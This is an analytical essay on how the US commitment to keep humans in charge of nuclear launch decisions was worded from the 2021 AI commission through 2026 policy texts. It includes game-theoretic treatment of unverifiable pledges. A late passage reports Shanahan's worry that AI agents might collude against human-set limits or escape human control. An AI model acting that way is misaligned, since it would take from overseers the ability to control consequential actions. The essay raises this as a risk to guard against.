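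On November 24, 2020, arms control experts met informally with representatives of the commission. The Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit, organized the meeting, and *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) described it in the association's magazine. The experts feared that if commanders on both sides relied on AI in battle, the fighting would become too fast for anyone to follow, which could lead to unintended nuclear use. They wanted humans to keep control of all decisions involving nuclear weapons. They also asked for automated "tripwires", which would block an escalatory move until a person approved it, and for talks with Russia and China about these risks.

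About seven weeks later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had a *Draft Final Report* (2021) in which the nuclear passage and its footnotes are almost word for word the same as in the final report. Commissioners discussed the draft in public that January.

The commission reserved only the decision to authorize nuclear use for humans, and it wanted AI's help with some of the rest. This was much less than the experts wanted, since "all decisions involving nuclear weapons" would include raising the alert level, sending bombers into the air and choosing targets. The commission came closer to the experts' recommendations on the talks and the tripwires, which Klare accurately describes as taken up "in one form or another". It also suggested a three-way agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, citing Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report for CNAS.

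It is also unclear how much of this came from the meeting. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had its own staff working on the question, and its *Staff List* names Shanahan, Horowitz and Scharre among dozens of outside contributors. The list does not give their topics, so Shanahan may have had nothing to do with the nuclear passage. Still, the commission had access to Shanahan, who had called nuclear use the ultimate human decision, and to Horowitz and Scharre, who had warned about automation in early warning.

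### AI in early warning

The commission said in a footnote to the recommendation that AI "should assist in some aspects" of nuclear command and control. Its examples were early warning, early launch detection, and combining data from several sensors to check a single sensor's detections. It thought this could "potentially eliminate false detections".

The word "should" goes further than anything Shanahan said at Georgetown, where he asked for time to test. The footnote includes no condition about testing, although the commission demanded rigorous testing of military AI elsewhere in the report.

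Combining sensors can help. Suppose a satellite and a radar each produce a false detection on one day in 100, for unrelated reasons. Both would be wrong on the same day about once in 27 years. But if one program interprets both, and a tenth of its mistakes about the satellite data carry over to the radar data, both would be wrong on the same day about once every two and a half years. The program could still be worth having if it made far fewer mistakes overall, but its designers would have to show that it did, and that it did not dismiss real attacks.

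The recommendation covered the decision to use nuclear weapons and did not ban AI from the rest of NC3. Chris McGuire, who worked on the commission's research staff and then at the White House, said in a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Nukes and AI*, that people sometimes "garble" it into "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI has to be throughout NC3 and will greatly benefit early warning, but that "pressing the button must stay with the president".

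McGuire is right about what the commission recommended, but the slogan is older. Breaking Defense used almost the same words in a September 2019 headline about Shanahan, and some people who repeat the slogan may be remembering that headline. McGuire also slightly broadens the commission's wording, from "some aspects" to "throughout".

Some people would prefer a broader limit on AI than the commission recommended. The Federation of American Scientists (2025), a nonprofit research group, reported some concern at a workshop about AI in any role related to nuclear decisions, including decision support and analysis. Presenters were less worried about AI whose output people have time to check. Early warning was the commission's main example of where AI should help, but it is one of the harder cases by that test because the whole process may have to fit into a few minutes.

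### Whether this was already policy

The commission's evidence of existing policy was one sentence from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), which says that the decision to use nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President". The sentence does not mention AI. The department's later online version of the chapter keeps the sentence and does not discuss AI.

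The handbook is also a weak source for policy. Its foreword calls it an unofficial guide that is "neither authoritative nor directive" and refers readers to laws, regulations and directives for definitive guidance. The commission could have cited better evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority to NSC-30, a policy paper whose conclusions the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and notes that the authority rests largely on policy tradition. The Joint Chiefs' 2020 doctrine also gives the decision to the president alone.

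Better sources would not have closed the gap, though, because "the president must authorize" and "only humans may authorize" are different rules. A colonel who launched a missile on his own initiative would break only the first rule. A president who ordered a machine to decide for him would break the second, but he might claim to have kept the first.

The Congressional Research Service (2020) told Congress that a president could also delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to others in the chain of command, and that people considered this option necessary during the Cold War. A general acting on delegated authority would satisfy the commission's rule. Policymakers in 1948 presumably never considered whether a president could delegate to a computer, so we can infer little from their silence.

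The commission was therefore right that in American practice a person decides, but it overstated how far anyone had turned that practice into a rule about AI. McGuire's account supports this. In mid-2021, by then at the White House, he suggested that the government state that it would not use AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea "weird" and asked why anyone would do that. This is one person's memory after about five years, but if it is accurate, the officials hadn't thought that anyone needed the rule, though they didn't object to it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review still included a version of it.

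### Responses approved in advance

Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president approve responses beforehand and that software later carry them out. It is hard to tell whether either rule forbids this. They would say that the president has authorized every response explicitly and in writing, so a human made the decision.

The handbook's sentence does not rule this out, because an explicit authorization can be years old. The next sentence suggests otherwise, since it describes a president who hears during a crisis about the likely results of a nuclear strike and its diplomatic and legal implications. NSC-30 similarly leaves the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Both passages imply that the president is thinking about an actual war, but they were meant to describe the normal procedure, not to forbid another one.

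The commission's reasoning about conventional weapons could support either side. It held that once a human has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, a machine can complete the later steps and the human remains accountable. Lowther and McGiffin could claim that their system works this way. But the commission added that how many steps a machine may take alone should depend on how uncertain its behavior is and what is at stake, and that a weapon operating for a long time in a changing environment may need fresh authorization more often. A launch system that waits for years, in a world that changes after the president has made his choices, would do poorly by all these criteria.

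The commission's description of Russia's system is better evidence of what it meant. It wrote that Russia had reportedly installed a dead hand "to automate nuclear launch authorization". In published accounts, a high official switches that system on and duty officers take the last step. If the commissioners counted even that as automated authorization, they would surely have said the same of an American system that needed no human for the last step. The wording therefore leaves some room for Lowther and McGiffin's argument, but the commission almost certainly did not intend this.

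McGuire told ChinaTalk that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but that after that "all bets are off" and AI might make many decisions, potentially including some about further nuclear use. The recommendation makes no exception for later decisions, since it covers "decisions to authorize nuclear weapons employment" without saying which ones. McGuire's version may be a realistic forecast of how a nuclear war would go, but it would allow AI to make decisions that could matter more than the first one. After a limited first strike, leaders could still stop before destroying each other's cities.

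### Why a pledge that nobody can check might help

The commission admitted that no one could verify a joint promise to keep humans in charge. It thought the promise could help anyway, because the nuclear powers face "a classic prisoner's dilemma". If each country were confident that the others were not building risky command systems, it "would have less incentive to develop such systems themselves".

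The commission's reasoning fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep humans in charge if the other does too, and automates only out of fear that the other will. It doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by automating no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. There, confidence that the other side will keep humans in charge doesn't reduce the incentive to automate.

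The table shows how one country might value the four possible outcomes in each game. The other country values them the same way from its own side. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher is better.

| This country | Its rival | Value in a prisoner's dilemma | Value in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps humans in charge | Keeps humans in charge | 3 | 4 |
| Automates | Keeps humans in charge | 4 | 3 |
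| Automates | Automates | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps humans in charge | Automates | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the first two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that automates alone gains an advantage, perhaps because its threats become more believable. In the assurance game, that advantage is not worth the added risk of an accidental war.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps humans in charge. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping humans in charge is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 on average, and automating is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 2. Automating is better by one point whatever *p* is, so a pledge that raises *p* doesn't change which choice is better. Only changing the payoffs would do that, for example through inspections with penalties for cheating.

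In the assurance game, keeping humans in charge is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Keeping humans in charge is better whenever *p* is above one half, so a pledge can matter if it raises a country's confidence above that level.

An unverifiable pledge might slightly change American leaders' confidence that Russia will keep humans in charge. Suppose that confidence starts at 45 percent. They expect Russia to sign with 90 percent probability if it intends to keep humans in charge, and with 60 percent probability if it secretly plans to automate. If Russia signs, their confidence should rise to about 55 percent, which is just enough. If Russia refuses, it should fall to about 17 percent. They learn more from a refusal than from a signature, because a country that plans to cheat can also sign.

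A country that planned to cheat would also have a reason to sign, because even in the assurance game it is better off if its rival believes the promise and doesn't automate. The required confidence could also be much higher than one half. If being the only country without automation were worth −5 instead of 1, because leaders feared a surprise attack that would kill them before they could respond, they would need to be about 88 percent sure that the other side wouldn't automate. A signature that raised their confidence from 45 to 55 percent would then not change their decision.

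The chapter seems to contradict itself on unverifiable commitments. The commission rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because no one could verify it and Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". A few pages later, it wanted unverifiable promises about nuclear weapons from the same two governments. These positions are consistent if a country that cheats would gain a real advantage from autonomous conventional weapons but mostly danger from automated nuclear launch. In that case, the commission applied the term "prisoner's dilemma" to the wrong problem. A simpler explanation is that a treaty would have restricted weapons the United States wanted, while the nuclear pledge would not have required it to give up anything.

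The commission was not very hopeful that Russia and China would make an equivalent commitment. Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been hesitant to say that their government would. If both countries refused, the commission wanted the United States to lead a "strong international pressure campaign" against them. That could make refusing more damaging, but it would also encourage governments to sign without meaning it, which would make any signature weaker evidence of a government's intentions.

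### Leaders who trust machines more than people

The argument for a pledge also assumes that countries automate because they fear one another. In another footnote, the commission conceded that they might have other reasons, "particularly if leadership trusts machines to execute launch orders more than humans". It thought that a political agreement was unlikely to address such motives, but that offering one would draw attention to irresponsible behavior.

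A leader like that prefers automation whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. He is worried that his own officers will refuse or be unable to launch, rather than trying to gain an advantage over anyone.

McGuire thinks this describes Russia. He told ChinaTalk that the Russians built their system because they don't trust their people to use the weapons, not because they saw a "dead hand gap" with the United States. He offered no evidence for this, and the design suggests at least one other motive. The Soviet system passed on the authority to launch only after it had lost contact with the leadership, so its builders evidently worried about an attack that killed the leaders in Moscow. That fear depends on American missiles rather than American software, so a US promise to keep humans in charge of launches would not make Moscow any harder to hit.

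## How the commitment was worded after 2021

In 2022 the United States put its commitment on nuclear launches in writing. The commitment was broader than the one the NSCAI had asked for, because it covered the actions that inform and carry out the president's decision as well as the decision itself. Some later texts kept this wording, while others returned to covering only the decision.

### "Informing and executing"

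In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave the United Nations a working paper on responsible conduct by nuclear powers, which Shanahan quotes in a note to his 2025 article. The three governments promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy. That October, the Department of Defense published the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, where the NSCAI had wanted its declaration to appear. In it, the department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

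Because it includes the word "executing", the 2022 wording rules out the automatic mode in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, even if the president made the decision years earlier. In that mode, no person would help establish that an attack was under way or carry out the response. Responses approved in advance might have satisfied the commission's rule. The 2022 wording still permits the proposal's manual mode, in which the president sees a suggested response and can reject it.

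The word "informing" brings the commitment closer to what Hyten said in 2018, when he wanted people at the radars as well as at the top. It is less clear how much the word requires, since an officer who merely passes on a program's summary is arguably in the loop. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, still found little clarity about what governments meant by "human in the loop" or "human control".

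Neither promise mentions AI, so they are broader in one respect, covering old rule-based programs as well as learned ones. But they would have been little help to a program manager who wanted to know whether a particular use of AI was allowed.

### The clause that the State Department dropped

In February 2023, the State Department published the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of good practices for governments to endorse. According to Shanahan, this version applied the same wording to AI, in a clause saying that governments "should" maintain human control over actions that inform and execute decisions on using nuclear weapons. The final version, which the United States announced that November, omits the clause and does not mention nuclear weapons.

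The United States may have dropped the clause without changing its position. Most of the countries it hoped would endorse the declaration have no nuclear weapons, so the clause was largely irrelevant to them and might have started an unrelated argument. The wording reappeared in September 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in Seoul. China did not sign the blueprint, but the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) counts 60 signatories, including the United States, Britain and France.

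### An order to the agencies

A month after the Seoul summit, the Biden administration made the promise an instruction to agencies. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) forbids them to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording is nearly the same as the Nuclear Posture Review's, but it names AI and applies to specific officials, including the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence.

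PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies* summarized the commitment as a ban on any system that would "automate the deployment of nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the original wording, which also covered informing decisions about their use.

One weakness of the ban is that it covers only AI that an agency uses "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human. If STRATCOM bought warning software to save time, and its officers gradually got used to approving whatever appeared on the screen, the ban would not apply because nobody had intended to remove them. Outsiders could not sue over it either, since the framework creates no rights enforceable in court.

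The framework's rules for "high-impact" AI might have done more to address AI that informs nuclear decisions. They apply to software whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, which would presumably include a program that judges whether an attack is under way. Before using such software, an agency had to test it in a realistic context, teach operators how it fails, and take steps against automation bias, which the JAIC had said little about in 2019. If applied strictly, the testing rule might have kept AI out of attack assessment, because nobody can stage a realistic nuclear attack, but agencies would more likely have settled for simulations.

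### Biden and Xi

On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", as the Future of Life Institute puts it. They also made a more general statement about the risks of AI. The agreement is not binding, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping it.

The two leaders did not mention informing or executing. The White House had used the wider wording a few weeks earlier, so the narrower version was probably the most that both sides would accept. Under it, either government could claim that a response approved in advance was a human decision, which the 2022 wording had ruled out. Shanahan describes the agreement as covering "the authorization or execution" of launches, which is broader than the agreement's wording.

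The commitment by China's president was still an advance, because in 2021 the NSCAI had doubted that China would make one. But in making it, he gave up nothing that China is known to have wanted.

### What Congress wrote

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets military policy, Congress stated as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that show an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A "dead hand", a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically, would conflict with that principle even if the president had chosen the response himself. Congress attached no penalty to this policy statement.

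The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act, finished on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Lawmakers from both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted the new text, most of which came from a Democratic bill, so the principle is not very controversial in Washington.

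The committee did not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed doing so in a separate bill eight days earlier. Targeting can matter almost as much as the order to launch. If a program picked a military base next to a capital city, the president might authorize what he thought was a limited strike and kill the leaders he hoped to negotiate with.

The draft also contains rules on testing and a repository for failures and near misses, which could help the Pentagon notice faults before they cause an accident. The department's operational test office would check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

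In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong rules in the act. Congress had not passed the act by early December, so the Senate committee's ban was not yet law.

| Text | Who made it or would have to follow it | Names AI? | What stays under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | No | Informing and executing the decision |
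| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | US government | No | Informing and executing the decision |
| Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | Governments that endorse it | Yes | Informing and executing the decision |
| Political Declaration, final version, November 2023 | Governments that endorse it | Yes | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons |
| White House framework, October 2024 | US national security agencies | Yes | Informing and executing the decision |
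| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Yes, in the same passage | The decision |
| Fiscal 2025 defense act | US government, as a statement of policy | Yes | Executing the decision |
| Senate committee's draft fiscal 2027 act | US military, if enacted | Yes | The decision to launch or detonate |

### Whether the promise still stood in December 2026

The promise that a human decides on a launch probably remained in effect. The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn it, the fiscal 2025 policy statement remained law, and the president kept his sole authority over nuclear weapons. The promise about informing the decision was less certain to be in effect.

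On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it rescinds and replaces the Biden memorandum that the 2024 framework was based on. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* says the new memorandum revokes "certain restrictions" from the Biden years. The framework's nuclear ban may have lapsed with the Biden memorandum, but the administration is not known to have said whether it did. If it did, the agencies lost an order that both named AI and covered the information reaching the president.

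The nearest thing to a restatement under Trump came from STRATCOM's commander, Gen. Anthony Cotton. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that it would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. Like Hyten's remarks in 2018, this statement has influence within the command but does not commit the president.

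The administration also voted against a United Nations resolution that demanded something similar. The General Assembly adopted the resolution, proposed by Mexico, on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" until they eliminate nuclear weapons. Britain and France also voted no, so all three countries that wrote the 2022 working paper opposed a text resembling their own promise. Every other nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

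These votes do not show support for automated launch. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against them, which no nuclear power was likely to welcome. The United States also objected to the UN's role. Explaining its vote against a broader resolution on military AI, it said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". According to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), it had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Its explanation did not address the nuclear resolution, but the same objection would apply.

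Even before the June memorandum, there was little public sign that the Pentagon was applying the commitment. Almost a year after the White House issued its framework, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quoted Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying there was "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell", on whether and how to put AI into NC3. Classified guidance may have existed. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still described human launch authority as "a broad political principle" in need of operational safeguards.

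### What worried Shanahan in 2025

Shanahan welcomed the Biden–Xi agreement in his September 2025 article but thought it drew attention away from a harder problem. He still believed that humans must decide on any launch. He wrote that automated launch is among the gravest risks, but that people understand it well and it is "relatively easy to proscribe". He worried more that AI used elsewhere would give leaders false confidence in what they know.

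"Relatively easy" is fair as a comparison, since writing a ban on automated launch is much simpler than regulating every program that might affect a president's beliefs. But governments have struggled to agree even on the ban, and Shanahan himself calls the international consensus one of principle rather than practice.

He sees four connected dangers. A flawed model, or one that an enemy has manipulated, could pass a small error to other systems, and the combined systems might behave in ways that nobody programmed. People under pressure might then trust the result too much. Enemies could add to the confusion with deepfakes of political leaders or with disinformation designed to set off warning indicators.

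Suppose analysts see a 5 percent chance that Russia is preparing a strike. They then receive a report that is four times as likely if Russia is preparing one as if it isn't, which should raise their estimate to about 17 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength should raise it to about 46 percent. But if both reports came from one program's reading of one satellite image, passed along by two systems, the estimate should stay at about 17 percent. Analysts could wrongly reach 46 percent without any program failing its own tests, though one program might have misread the image.

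Shanahan's next concern is AI in systems outside nuclear command, such as conventional sensors, intelligence networks and weapons. A president's advisers may not know that software shaped the information in front of them. One of his examples is Project Maven, which he used to run. In 2019 he had started with conventional uses partly because mistakes there would do less harm. He now argues that those uses could influence nuclear decisions too, so AI's mistakes could affect nuclear command even if AI were left out of it.

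Shanahan also thought that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, posed a more immediate risk than people realized. An analyst might use one to summarize reports for an unrelated purpose, and the summary could end up in nuclear planning without being labeled as AI-generated. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He called the models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for this work. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still have very little real data on nuclear decisions to learn from.

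He had a different worry about agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals across networks with little supervision. He expected enforcing limits on an agent to be much harder than giving it a task. In a note, he raised the possibility of models and agents working together toward objectives that go against the limits people set. He had dismissed comparisons with Skynet in 2019, but by 2025 he counted software that escapes human control among the nuclear risks.

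### How his reasons changed

In 2025 Shanahan kept both of his Georgetown reasons, human responsibility and immature technology, but added to them.

For the first, he now argued that machines cannot replicate human common sense, causal reasoning, emotional awareness or moral judgment. This makes his case depend more on what machines can do, which is risky because he also expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security work. If a future model reasoned better than any president about cause and effect, part of his argument would fail. The claim that someone must answer for the decision would still hold, and he would have done better to rest his case on that.

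His newer worries depend less on the technology being immature. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but it would also be used in more systems, and people would have more reason to trust it. In 2019 he wanted time to test the technology, but by 2025 he thought that no existing model or simulation could capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, so testing one program at a time would not be enough. He wanted militaries to map how AI in one place affects decisions in another, have teams try to break those connections, and ban particular uses if the combined risk was too high.

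He also raised a danger unrelated to software errors. If AI let one country track another's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. A leader with that fear would face the time pressure that Lowther and McGiffin described, even if he kept AI out of his own command system.

Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he also quoted Cotton's promise to use AI to speed up decision-making. These are consistent only if Cotton meant STRATCOM's other work, or if software that helps with a decision doesn't count as part of the formal procedure. The second reading would mean that Shanahan's statement offers almost no reassurance, since he was warning about informal influence.

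### The case for AI in NC3

Supporters of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) mostly accept that a human should make the launch decision, and argue that software would help that person make it well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and other signals. Early warning is already partly automated, and Agahi thinks AI could improve how it processes, verifies and presents information (*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026).

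How much time AI could save depends on which steps cause the delay. Software can shorten the work of sorting and comparing data, but it can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, so the wait for a second, independent sensor would remain. The larger benefit may come earlier, over the days or weeks of a crisis, when a program could go through far more intelligence than any staff could and identify an apparent preparation for war as a routine exercise. Shanahan feared that hidden errors would spread in this same work.

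He still expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance. Maintenance is the easiest of these uses to defend because a wrong forecast about a part usually means an unnecessary repair or a missile temporarily out of service. Planning is harder to defend because it determines the options a president sees.

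Keeping AI out of nuclear warning would also leave the job to people, who make mistakes too. Shanahan concedes in a note that people can err by dismissing a machine in favor of gut instinct, and that in a nuclear crisis this could be as disastrous as trusting it too much. For example, if a program correctly reported that an alarm was false and a frightened general overruled it, the president might still launch despite having a human in the loop.
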